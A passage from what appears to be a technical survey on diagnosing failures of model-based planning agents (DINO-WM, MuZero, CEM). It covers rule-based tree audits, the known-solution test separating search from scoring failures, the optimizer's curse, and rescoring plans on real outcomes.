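Language models could do some of the reading. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 answer 21 questions about recorded trees from a small grid game with slippery ice. Fifteen answers mentioned all the evidence the researchers looked for, but the researchers checked only whether the evidence appeared. Their sample answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another, so an auditor would have to check every number against the log.

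### Turning flaws into rules

Most of the flaws in the case study break a simple rule of the game, so a computer can search for them. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, adapted CHECKLIST, a method for testing language software, to planning agents. Their system stores the agent's trees in a database and turns each rule into a query that returns every violation. It supports three kinds of rules:

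- **State rules** apply to a single predicted state. For example, a lane with no immortal building must not contain immortals.
- **Transition rules** compare a state with the one predicted to follow it. For example, a base's health must not rise by more than 5 points (full health is 2,000).
- **Symmetry rules** compare the predictions for a state and its mirror image. For example, if the two lanes swap places, the marines predicted for the top lane must appear in the bottom lane instead.

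The original tree doesn't contain the mirrored states, so the system has to run the agent's networks on them. (Software engineers call a similar approach metamorphic testing.)

The developers applied their rules to one game lost by an agent that wins 80% to 90% of its games against other agents. Its trees for 29 decisions contained 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of them, or about a quarter, the enemy's top base regained health. The agent's own top base violated the same rule in 2,403 transitions. The query for immortals without a building found 663 states, 611 of them in the last tree before the loss, while the same query for banelings found only two. The developers suspect that the agent saw too few immortals in training because it rarely buys them. If so, training it on more games with immortals would be the repair.

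Lam and colleagues also asked seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning to write rules. None of them knew the game or the agent. After a 30-minute tutorial, they wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game and that 12 would usually, but not always, hold. The other 16 were wrong, so an auditor should check a rule before treating its violations as flaws. About two thirds of the 110 usable rules were not variations on examples the students had seen. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the rules helped the students explain a defeat.

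Experts don't always know where to set a rule's threshold, so *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2020) presents a method that lets them leave it open. An expert might write that a robot should move fast when the probability of a clear path is at least x. A solver then finds the value of x that fits as many logged decisions as possible and flags those that don't fit. This method finds unusual decisions but doesn't identify the component that caused them. It can also miss a mistake that the agent makes consistently, because the solver will fit the threshold to the mistake.

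### Did the flaw change the decision?

The Tug of War agent wins most of its games, so many of the errors in its trees probably don't matter. The auditor can find out whether a particular error caused a decision by correcting the error and recomputing the tree.

Suppose the agent has to choose between actions A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The values below are invented chances of winning.

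| | A's replies | A's worst case | B's replies | B's worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 0.70, 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66, 0.58 | 0.58 | A |
| Change A's 0.70 to 0.64 | 0.64, 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66, 0.58 | 0.58 | A |
| Change A's 0.62 to 0.50 | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66, 0.58 | 0.58 | B |

The value of 0.70 was wrong, but it didn't affect the choice because the opponent would have picked the other reply. The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. Lowering 0.70 to 0.59 still leaves A ahead, while lowering 0.62 to 0.57 makes the agent choose B. Changing B's 0.66 alone can't affect the choice, since B's worst case would still be 0.58 or less.

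For a real tree, the check has four steps.

1. Recompute the choice from the logged values, and confirm that it matches what the agent did.
2. Correct the flawed entry. If the error is in a predicted state, run the ranker, the world model and the value function again for everything below that state.
3. Pass the new values back to the start and see whether the choice changes.
4. Repeat this with all known flaws corrected together.

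The last step catches errors that change the decision only when they are corrected together. For example, if B's replies had values of 0.60 and 0.58 and both should have been 0.70, the agent would still choose A if only one value were corrected, but would choose B if both were.

A rule often shows that a prediction is wrong without showing what it should have been. If a base can't regain health, a predicted increase must be wrong, but the true value could be anything from zero to the previous level. The auditor can get the right state from a simulator or try several values across the permitted range. If the agent chooses the same action for all of them, the error probably didn't cause the decision. If the choice changes, the auditor still has to replay the episode with the new action, because that action might also have lost the game.

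Lam and colleagues write that an error like the immortals without a building could completely change how the agent evaluates a state and the actions leading to it. They report how many violations they found but don't say how many decisions would have changed without the errors.

In Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing agents use, the auditor has to rerun the search with the corrected value and the same random numbers. Recomputing the final values isn't enough, because the search uses the values found so far to choose which branch to explore next, so the corrected value could have led to a different tree.

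### When the states aren't readable

A rule about base health works only if the tree contains a number for base health. MuZero, a Google DeepMind agent that plays Go, chess and Atari games, has no such numbers in its tree. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) explain in *What model does MuZero learn?* that its world model learns to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices of action, not the next state of the game. Lam and colleagues therefore exclude agents like MuZero from their method. DINO-WM's image features cause the same problem.

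A decoder network can help by turning these internal states back into images. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder on five games. In the board game Gomoku, the decoded boards in a sample tree were accurate for legal positions but blurry for impossible ones. The images became less accurate further into the future and were worse for Atari games. Training the decoder alongside the agent changes the agent, so this method can't explain a failure by an existing agent.

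Like the Tug of War tree, the Gomoku trees continued past the end of the game, but their values stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond it. This flaw led the Tug of War agent to overrate a losing path but was mostly harmless in Gomoku, which is another reason to recompute a decision before blaming a visible error.

*LePlanner* (2026) describes a decoder that researchers can train after the agent is finished. It compares three images: the real scene, the same scene after encoding and decoding, and the decoded prediction. The world model can't be responsible for a difference between the first two images, because it hasn't predicted anything yet. Only the difference between the second and third counts as a world-model error.

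In one navigation episode, this comparison showed the predicted agent stuck at a wall while the real agent went through the doorway, and the episode still succeeded. The Push-T decoder is much less reliable. Always guessing the average image gave only 3.7 times as much error on new images as the decoder did, and *LePlanner* warns against treating blur as evidence about the world model.

*LePlanner* attributes any difference between the real and re-decoded scenes to the decoder, but the encoder may also have lost the detail. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports that decoded Push-T images show the block in the right place but blur its rotation, for both the frames the model received and those it predicted. Prediction errors can't explain the blur in the decoded images of received frames. The agent may be fine if the decoder lost the rotation, but if the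 encoder lost it, the evaluation function can't measure whether the block is at the right angle.

Even a clear decoded plan may not drive the agent's actions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without an explicit world model. They decoded its planned routes from its internal activity, then altered that activity to represent a longer route. The agent took the longer walking route in 90% to 99% of tests, depending on the layer they altered, and pushed a box along the longer route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size worked at most 34% of the time. An auditor who relies on a decoded plan would want to run a similar test.

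### What the tree leaves out

In *Beyond Value*, Lam and colleagues assume that the search algorithm is sound, so every mistake must come from something the agent learned. This lets people check one prediction at a time without understanding the whole tree. But minimax only picks the best action in the tree, and the ranker may already have removed thousands of purchases. If the winning purchase was one of them, every prediction in the tree could be correct, and no rule would find a violation. The ranker might also have removed the opponent's strongest reply, which would make a bad purchase look safe.

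Lam and colleagues count the ranker among the learned parts, but their rules test only the predictions and values of states, not which actions the ranker removed. This is a serious gap because search can cause many of an agent's failures, as it did in DINO-WM. To find such a failure, the auditor has to take an action that isn't in the tree and see how the agent would have scored it.

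## Telling a search failure from a scoring failure

To check whether the search missed a good plan, an auditor can take an action sequence known to solve the task and compute the score the agent would have given it. A score higher than those of all the logged candidates suggests a search failure, while a score lower than that of the bad plan the agent chose suggests a scoring failure.

### The known-solution test

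The test needs the log of one decision, a copy of the agent's components and a known solution. For an agent that minimizes a cost, such as DINO-WM, the test has five steps.

1. Restore the start state, execute the known solution and confirm that it succeeds.
2. Confirm that the agent could have chosen it. If the plan is too long or contains actions the designer didn't permit, the action abstraction excluded it and the search could never have tried it.
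3. Rescore some logged candidates and check that their costs match the log. Jia and colleagues reproduced the stored costs of CEM's last round bit for bit on all 64 of their development tasks.
4. Have the world model predict the outcome of the known solution, and compute the cost of that prediction with the same encoder and goal image.
5. Compare this cost with the lowest cost of any candidate. If the known solution costs less, the decision is a search failure. If it costs the same or more, the decision is a scoring failure, because the known solution would not have come first even if the search had tried it.

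Step 4 has to use the predicted outcome, not the real one the auditor saw in step 1, because the agent had only predictions when it made the decision.

In one of Jia and colleagues' Push-T tasks, the known solution has a cost of 0.091 and the best recorded candidate has a cost of 0.33, so this is a search failure. In a task where a robot arm has to open a door, the known solution has a predicted cost of 1.00 and CEM's lowest-cost candidate has a predicted cost of 0.79. The world model predicts that this plan opens the door, but in the simulator the door stays half open, so this is a scoring failure. The ratio of the known solution's cost to the candidate's (0.28 and 1.27 here) is worth reporting along with the label, since a small change in either cost could change the label when the ratio is close to 1.

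### Origins in speech recognition and translation

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) calls this comparison the optimization verification test. In its example, someone says "I love machine learning" and a speech recognizer outputs "I love robots". The recognizer can score any sentence by estimating its probability given the recording, but there are far too many sentences to score them all. It therefore uses beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the few best partial ones. If the correct sentence scores higher than "I love robots", the search failed to find it; otherwise, the scoring is at fault.

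Ng recommends running the test on many errors before deciding what to work on. If 95% are scoring errors, even a perfect search would realistically remove only about 5% of the errors. Ng also applies the test to a helicopter that has learned to land with its engine off, using a human pilot's landing as the reference. The pilot's landing only has to be better than the helicopter's, so an auditor can likewise use a clumsy demonstration as long as it succeeds.

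Ng compares the known solution with the system's output, while Jia and colleagues compare it with the lowest-cost candidate. These tests can disagree when CEM executes the mean of its final bell curve. If the executed mean has a cost of 0.50, the lowest-cost candidate 0.30 and the known solution 0.40, the failure counts as a search failure under Ng's test and a scoring failure under Jia and colleagues' test. Jia and colleagues' test seems more useful for an audit, because the agent had already found a candidate it scored better than the known solution. On 96 Push-T episodes with two world models, the two tests agreed on every failure.

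Jia and colleagues trace their test to machine translation, citing *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019). That study separated the same two kinds of error, but without a reference translation. Stahlberg and Byrne found the translation with the best possible score and checked whether beam search had found it. They could do this because a translation's score is the logarithm of its probability, which falls with every added word. Once a partial translation scores below the best complete one found so far, no continuation can score higher than that complete translation, so the program can drop the partial one.

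Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. Beam search that kept ten partial translations missed the best-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and keeping 100 only reduced this to 53.6%. However, the score was also seriously flawed, because the best-scoring translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Beam search's misses had masked this flaw, so when they replaced beam search with exact search, translation quality fell from 30.3 to 2.1 on the standard BLEU scale.

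The same thing could happen in an audit. Suppose an empty translation scores −8, the correct translation −10 and the beam search output −12. The known-solution test would indicate a search failure because the correct translation scores higher than the output, but a perfect search would return the empty translation, which has the highest score of the three.

Exact search isn't practical for DINO-WM. The planner's cost function depends only on where a plan ends, so the search can't safely drop a bad partial plan, which may still end well. The auditor therefore needs a known solution. If there isn't one, another planner's candidates may help. *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* (2017) describes this approach for two translation systems. Each system scores the other's list of best translations and picks the one it scores highest. If that translation is better than the one the system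 produced itself, its search must have missed something.

### Results from four simulated environments

Jia and colleagues applied the test to short tasks. For Push-T, they took 30 consecutive steps from a recorded demonstration, replayed them in the simulator and used the final frame as the goal, so the recorded actions are known to reach it. The agent's plans also cover 30 steps, so it could have chosen those actions. Full success requires both the block and the pusher to end close enough to their goals.

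They first used 64 development tasks, on which they made all their design decisions. CEM with DINO-WM failed 20 of them, and 17 of those failures were search failures. These tasks came from the world model's training data, where its predictions are probably most accurate. They then tested on 96 official evaluation episodes from trajectories the model had not seen, and added JEPA-WM, a related world model that uses the same kind of image features.

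The other environments are Wall, where a dot has to pass through the only door in a wall; Metaworld, where a robot arm handles objects; and RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. In Wall, the known solution is a script that steers the dot through the door to the goal. The RoboCasa tests also used V-JEPA-2-AC, a larger world model trained on recordings of real robots.

| Tasks | World model | Failures | Search failures | Scoring failures | Candidates compared |
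|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, development (64) | DINO-WM | 20 | 17 | 3 | 900 of 9,000 |
| Push-T, official (96) | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 | 5 | all 9,000 |
| Push-T, official (96) | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 | 5 | all 9,000 |
| Wall (64) | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 | 6 | last 300 |
| Metaworld (112) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 | 67 | all 4,500 |
| Metaworld (112) | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 | 85 | all 4,500 |
| RoboCasa (90) | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 | 15 | all 4,500 |
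| RoboCasa (90) | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 | 10 | all 4,500 |

The same planner and the same type of world model therefore fail for different reasons in different environments. Before running the tests, Jia and colleagues wrote down which label would be in the majority on the official Push-T episodes, Wall and Metaworld, and they were right each time.

Some of these labels are less certain than others because the costs being compared are closer. In Wall's 19 search failures, the known solution's cost was at most half that of the lowest-cost candidate, and in the 6 scoring failures it was at least three times as high. In the ten RoboCasa failures with V-JEPA-2-AC, it was only 3% to 19% higher. The RoboCasa tasks are also fairly easy, since an arm that stays still solves 69 of the 90. The 96 official Push-T episodes come from only 21 trajectories, so they provide less independent evidence than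 96 separate trajectories would. The two environments where search failures dominate are both simple and two-dimensional.

### Executing the candidates

The known-solution test doesn't show whether the search also tried a different plan that would have worked. The auditor can find out by executing the candidate plans.

For each of the 64 Push-T development tasks, Jia and colleagues saved all 300 candidates from each of CEM's first, fifteenth and thirtieth rounds, then executed all 900 in the simulator from the task's start state. The best-scoring candidate succeeded in 44 tasks. In 3 of the 20 failures, at least one other recorded candidate succeeded, so perfect scoring of the 900 could have raised the total to 47. In the other 17, none of the recorded candidates succeeded.

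The 3 tasks that could have succeeded with a different choice among the recorded candidates are the same 3 that the known-solution test labeled scoring failures. The two checks also agreed on the 8 tasks that a second version of CEM failed. This version sampled only plans that end with the pusher at its goal. In all 8 tasks, none of the recorded candidates succeeded, and the known solution scored better than every recorded candidate.

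Jia and colleagues also trained 20 models on the real outcomes to choose among the candidates, and none beat the agent's own cost. But when they added 100 noisy copies of the known solution to each task's candidates, selecting by the unchanged cost gave a successful plan in 63 of the 64 tasks. This is strong evidence that the cost can be used to identify a good plan on these tasks and that CEM rarely generates one.

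This took 115,200 executions for the two versions of CEM, or about eight minutes on an ordinary processor. The check is much less practical on a physical robot, which would have to return to the same start state 900 times. It also covers only a tenth of the candidates CEM tried, so the limit of three rescues applies only to the recorded candidates, and one of the other 8,100 could have worked.

### The optimizer's curse

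Scoring failures can occur even when the world model's errors are small on average, because the search picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. That candidate may be good, or an error in the world model may have made its predicted cost much too low. As the search compares more candidates, the largest underestimate is likely to grow.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions. Even if each estimate is right on average, the option with the best estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated. In the paper's simplest example, three options have equal value and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The best of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. This overestimate falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and to 0.21 when they are 2 apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction,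 which replaced figures that were too low.

Jia and colleagues apply this to planning by splitting the cost into two parts:

predicted cost = real-outcome cost + prediction error

The real-outcome cost is the same score applied to the outcome that actually follows. Suppose N candidates have the same real-outcome cost, and their errors are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The chance that one error is more than t standard deviations below zero shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). Among N candidates, the largest such error should therefore be near the t for which N × e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln N). The cheapest candidate then looks better than it is by up to about

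σ × √(2 ln N)

For the 9,000 candidates of one DINO-WM decision, this comes to 4.27σ. The exact average is slightly lower, at about 3.83σ.

In the following invented case, the known solution has a real-outcome cost of 0.40, and all 9,000 candidates fail, each with a real-outcome cost of 1.00. The columns differ only in the size of the prediction errors.

| | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from the formula, σ√(2 ln N) | 0.21 | 0.85 |
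| Average error in favor of the cheapest candidate | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Average predicted cost of the cheapest candidate | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Average predicted cost of the known solution | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Usual label | search failure | scoring failure |

With small errors, the known solution's estimated cost remains clearly lower than every candidate's, so the test gives a search label, meaning that the search missed this solution. With errors four times as large, a failing plan has a lower estimated cost than the known solution about four times out of five, although its real outcome is just as bad. Jia and colleagues prove a related guarantee. With 9,000 candidates, the test gives a search label at least 95% of the time if the known solution's real cost is at least about 10σ below every candidate's. The gap of 0.60 is 12σ in the first column and only 3σ in the second.

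The size of the errors matters much more than the number of candidates. Doubling σ doubles the limit, while quadrupling the candidates to 36,000 raises it only from 4.27σ to 4.58σ. This may explain why a smaller search didn't help on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues cut the search from 4,500 candidates to 450 in 28 development tasks, and every failure was still a scoring failure.

The Metaworld results with DINO-WM also show the curse directly. CEM's lowest-cost candidate had a median predicted cost of 0.32 but a median real-outcome cost of 0.63. It failed in 68 tasks, and in all 68 the real outcome was worse than predicted. The known solution had a median predicted cost of 0.58, although its real-outcome cost was 0. The same cost function separates successes from failures well when Jia and colleagues apply it to real outcomes.

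The formula is only a rough guide for a real planner. It assumes that the candidates don't depend on the errors, but CEM draws each new round around the plans that scored best in the last one, which can lead it toward plans that the world model overrates. But similar plans probably have similar errors, so 9,000 clustered candidates offer fewer chances of a lucky error than 9,000 independent ones. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their formulas as predictions to test rather than guarantees about CEM.

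### Goals beyond the planning horizon

The known-solution test doesn't work when the goal is too far away for any plan to reach. In the official version of Metaworld, the goal is 100 steps ahead, but a plan covers only 30 steps, so the auditor can give the agent only the first 30 actions of the known solution to score.

Those actions may score badly even if they are part of a good plan. Suppose a robot has to open a door and then return its hand to where it started. A sensible plan spends the first 30 steps moving the hand to the handle. At that point the door is still closed and the hand is far from its final position, so the scene may look less like the goal image than if the robot had done nothing. A cost that measures the distance to the goal image will then be lower for doing nothing, even if every prediction is correct.

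Jia and colleagues ran the test on this version anyway. CEM with DINO-WM failed 44 of 56 episodes, and the expert's first 30 actions never scored better than all of CEM's candidates. This isn't evidence of the fault found on the shorter tasks, although it looks like the 67 scoring failures out of 67 there. A perfect world model might have given the same result, so this doesn't show that the world model needs better training.

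Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how far away a target can be before the score stops ranking actions reliably. Using expert demonstrations from Metaworld, they scored the expert's next actions and 100 random alternatives with several world models. The models predicted five control steps ahead, and the score was the smallest distance between any predicted state and a target further along the demonstration. They counted a ranking as reliable if, on average, at most 10% of the random alternatives scored better than the expert. Rankings were reliable only for targets up to five to ten control steps away, whereas the full tasks take 16 to 53.

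Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the world model with the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors, and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. The planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away. When the target was 20 steps away but predictions still covered only five, success fell to 41%, about the same as the 40% with the learned model. When the learned models predicted all the way to the target, they again ranked the expert's actions reliably, at least up to 20 steps. They conclude that planning with short predictions needs either closer targets or a score that measures progress instead of distance.

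Before running the test, an auditor should cut the known solution to the length of one plan and check that it still reaches the goal. If it doesn't, the auditor can pick a closer goal from the demonstration and have the agent plan for that, as Jia and colleagues did with their 30-step tasks. The resulting label is meaningful, but it applies to a new decision on an easier task. The original failure may come from the plan length, which is part of the action abstraction, or from a score that doesn't reflect progress.

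Labels from short tasks may not hold for longer ones either. Jia and colleagues moved the Push-T goal 60 steps away on 32 development tasks and doubled the plan length to match. With DINO-WM, 13 of 25 failures were scoring failures, compared with 3 of 20 with the closer goal. With JEPA-WM, 18 of 19 were still search failures. Prediction errors that grow with plan length could explain DINO-WM's change.

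### What a label leaves open

A search label means the agent scored one working plan above everything it tried, but a larger search might still fail. It might miss the known solution, or find a bad plan that the agent scores even higher, like the empty translation. An agent that executes the mean of its best plans might also sample the known solution and not carry it out, because averaging would mix it with other plans.

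A scoring label doesn't show that the search was good enough. The agent may have missed another working plan that it would have scored above all its candidates. Ng's estimate that better search can fix only the search errors is therefore too strict. When Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many candidates on the official Push-T episodes, it solved 16 of the 52 tasks with search labels and 3 of the 10 with scoring labels, about the same proportion.

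The label depends on the known solution, so it's worth repeating the test with a second one. For the 20 Push-T development failures, Jia and colleagues made noisy copies of each known solution, kept the 34 to 60 per task that still succeeded, and reran the test with each. Most copies gave the original label in all 20 cases, though for search failures an average of about 11% gave a different one. On Metaworld, 50 failures had another successful plan to use as a reference, and only one label changed, by a margin of 0.3% in cost.

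An incomplete log can make a scoring failure look like a search failure, but not the reverse. This happens when the log leaves out a candidate that scored better than the known solution. The labels for Wall and the Push-T development tasks could be wrong in this way, because Jia and colleagues recorded only some of the candidates in both. They recorded every candidate on the official Push-T episodes, and using only the last 300 there would not have changed any label.

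Even a confident diagnosis of a scoring failure leaves two possible causes, the world model and the evaluation function, because the predicted cost depends on both. Ng faced a similar problem with the helicopter, which learned to fly in a simulator. In the lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng checks the simulator first. If the helicopter flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is at fault. Ng compares the helicopter's score with the human pilot's only if it also flies badly in simulation. For a planning agent, the corresponding check is to score the real outcomes of the plans as well as the predicted ones.

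## Telling a world-model error from an evaluation error

A scoring failure can come from the world model or the evaluation function. To tell which, an auditor can execute both the bad plan and a good one, then apply the same evaluation function to the real outcomes. If the good plan now scores higher, the evaluation function ranks the real outcomes correctly, so the world model's prediction was at fault. If the bad plan still scores higher, the evaluation function was at fault, because the real outcomes contain no prediction error.

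### Rescoring the real outcomes

For an agent like DINO-WM, the test has five steps.

1. Choose the plans to compare. They should include the candidate with the lowest predicted cost and at least one successful plan that did not produce the goal image.
2. Execute each plan from the restored start state, and use the task's own criterion to decide whether it succeeded.
3. Encode the final image of each run with the agent's encoder, and compute its cost with the agent's cost function. This is the real-outcome cost.
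4. Rank the plans by predicted cost and again by real-outcome cost.
5. Compare both rankings with the successes and failures from step 2.

The condition in step 1 matters because the goal image in these tests is often the last frame of the known solution. The known solution then has a real-outcome cost of 0 however poor the evaluation function is, so comparing only this plan with the bad one would never reveal an evaluation error.

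Jia and colleagues report both costs for the door-opening task on Metaworld. The demonstration in the table comes from a different episode.

| Plan | Predicted cost | Real-outcome cost | Door opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM's lowest-cost candidate | 0.79 | 1.67 | no |
| Demonstration | 1.01 | 0.35 | yes |
| Known solution | 1.00 | 0 | yes |

The world model made the failing plan look 0.88 better than it was and the demonstration 0.66 worse. The demonstration ranks above the failing plan when both are evaluated on their real outcomes, so the world model caused this failure.

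### When real outcomes correct the ranking

An auditor can use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to summarize how well the costs separate successes from failures across many decisions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Suppose two successes have costs of 0.2 and 0.5, and two failures have costs of 0.4 and 0.9. The success has the lower cost in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

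Jia and colleagues measured this on 112 short Metaworld tasks with DINO-WM. For each task, they executed two of CEM's plans and two demonstrations. The AUROC was 0.54 for predicted costs and 0.94 for costs computed from real outcomes.

These figures combine tasks that may have generally higher or lower costs, so the researchers also compared plans within each task, this time including the known solution. The successful plan had the lower real-outcome cost in 98% of pairs but the lower predicted cost in only 25%. The 25% figure is below chance because half of the plans other than the known solution came from CEM, which had selected them for low predicted cost, so it doesn't measure the world model's accuracy on plans in general.

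A fairer sample comes from 168 other Metaworld tasks, where the researchers executed 30 demonstrations per task that CEM had no part in choosing.

| Rule for choosing among the 30 demonstrations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 45% |
| Lowest predicted cost | 50% |
| Lowest real-outcome cost | 80% |
| A successful one whenever there is one | 95% |

Removing the prediction errors gains 30 percentage points. The remaining 15 points are successes that the cost fails to select even when it scores real outcomes, so the evaluation function also makes errors. Some of these may be near misses, since all the pairs that the real-outcome cost misordered in the 112 earlier tasks were close to the 5 cm limit for success.

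The same pattern appears on RoboCasa. With DINO-WM, the AUROC within a task rose from 0.55 on predictions to 0.89 on real outcomes across 49 development tasks. With V-JEPA-2-AC, it rose from 0.38 to 0.97 on a smaller sample. In a typical task, 64% of DINO-WM's squared prediction error was the same for every candidate, so it could not have affected the choice.

If the world model is at fault, retraining it should help more than changing the cost. Jia and colleagues tried both on 90 other RoboCasa tasks. They retrained each predictor on half of the demonstrations and tested it on tasks from the other half. Successes rose from 75 to 82 with DINO-WM and from 80 to 84 with V-JEPA-2-AC. They also tried a new cost that compares the predicted change in the scene with the required change. The new cost had raised DINO-WM's AUROC on the development tasks from 0.55 to 0.77, but successes went from 75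 to 74 with DINO-WM and stayed at 80 with V-JEPA-2-AC. CEM had found failing plans that also scored better than the known solution under the new cost.

Rescoring has a similar limit. It shows how the score would rank the existing candidates if the predictions were correct, but a search guided by correct predictions would have produced different candidates. In *IMWM*, for example, the failures that remained with the real simulator as the predictor were search failures.

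### When the ranking stays wrong

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found a case where real outcomes hardly help. They ran a small search in 144 episodes per task and executed all 64 candidate plans from its last round. They computed each plan's true cost J by dividing its final distance from the goal by the largest distance that still counts as success, so a plan succeeds if J is below 1.

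Their measure, normalized regret, compares the agent's choice with a random one:

normalized regret = sum of (J of the top-scored plan − lowest J) / sum of (average J − lowest J)

Both sums run over all episodes. The result is 0 if choosing by score always gives the best candidate and 1 if it does no better than choosing at random. For example, suppose an episode has four candidates with true costs of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0, and the agent picks the second. Its regret is 0.5 and a random pick's average regret is 1.0, so the normalized regret is 0.5.

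The table shows the results for the world model JEPA-WM. In PointMaze, the agent has to push a ball through a U-shaped maze.

| Task | Predicted outcomes | Real outcomes | Real outcomes, wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Metaworld (reaching past a wall) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

On PointMaze, nearly all the regret disappears when real outcomes replace the world model's predictions, so the world model was at fault. On Push-T, very little disappears, so the evaluation function was mostly at fault. DINO-WM gives almost the same results, with regret falling from 0.59 to 0.08 on PointMaze and from 0.57 to 0.51 on Push-T.

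The last column is a control in which Zhang and Li scored the real outcomes against the previous episode's goal. If the score still ranked plans well, it would depend on something other than the goal, such as how much the plan moves the scene. On the first three tasks, the ranking became no better than random, as it should.

The Push-T result seems to conflict with the tests on noisy copies of the known solution, where the same kind of cost almost always identified a successful plan. Much of the difference comes from the candidates. Zhang and Li's had already passed several rounds of selection by the same cost, so the remaining differences were probably those it measures worst. Candidates from the first round had a normalized regret of only 0.31 on predicted outcomes. Only about a quarter of the last rounds contained a successful plan, so normalized regret there mostly reflects how the cost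 orders failing plans. When a round did contain a successful plan, the top-scored candidate succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 7% for a random one. The cost can therefore often identify a successful plan on Push-T, but it ranks near misses poorly.

The Metaworld row also differs from Jia and colleagues' result. The row comes from another task, on which none of the planner's candidates succeeded, so there was no successful candidate for the cost function to score best. An auditor should report which candidates the test ranked, since a different set can change the verdict.

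### Why average prediction error is weak evidence

A world model can have a low average error on recorded data and still be wrong about the few things that decide a plan. Measuring that error takes less effort than executing candidates, but it can't replace it. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train a world model to predict the next step well and hope that this will make the agent perform well, but the paper showed that better prediction doesn't always lead to better performance.

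Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this with models whose errors they controlled. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Twelve numbers described the state. Six mattered for the task, such as the agent's position and whether it had the key, and six didn't, such as the position of a distracting object. Each model used the game's true rules plus random noise. The evaluation function gave the planner the exact value of each predicted state, so only prediction errors could cause failures.

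| | Noise only in irrelevant numbers | Noise mostly in relevant numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Total prediction error | 0.151 | 0.152 |
| Decision-relevant prediction error | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Success | 97% | 37% |

The second row is their proposed measure. It averages the squared error over ten predicted steps but gives each number j a weight w_j:

decision-relevant error = average over steps of Σ w_j × (predicted value of j − true value of j)²

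The weights add up to 1, and irrelevant numbers get a weight of 0. Across 48 such models, the rank correlation with success was −0.98 for this measure and −0.32 for total error. (A correlation of −1 would mean that success always falls as the error rises.)

This result follows partly from the setup, because the planner never uses the irrelevant numbers. Among seven models that Wang and colleagues trained on data, neither measure reliably ranked the models by success rate. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded in only 4% of episodes.

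A low average error can also hide bad predictions of rare events. One model learned from 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. At the moment of pickup, it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", where a value below 0.5 means no. The planner's predictions therefore never showed the door opening, and it failed every episode. Yet the model's average error on the "carrying the key" value was slightly lower than that of a model with better training data. An auditor should check predictions at the events a plan depends on, such as a grasp or a first contact, separately from the average.

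Another difficulty is that nobody knows the weights in most real tasks. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate them by training a value function and measuring how much its output changed when they altered each number. The estimates put 39% to 42% of the total weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure correlated with success at only −0.24, no better than total error. Even with hand-picked weights, wrongly including a single irrelevant number weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. The weights also depend on the task. When a color that had been irrelevant began to show which of two goals was safe, a model with noise in that color fell from 97% to 82% success.

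### Value equivalence

The theory behind these results is value equivalence. It starts from the Bellman update, which estimates how good a state s is by looking one step ahead:

updated value of s = average of [reward + γ × v(next state)]

Here v assigns a value to each state, γ is the discount, and the average is over a given policy's actions and the model's predicted next states. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if they give the same updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. If v doesn't depend on the color of the walls, a model that always predicts the wrong color can be equivalent to the real environment. With more policies and value functions in the set, fewer models are equivalent to the environment, until only a perfect model is left.

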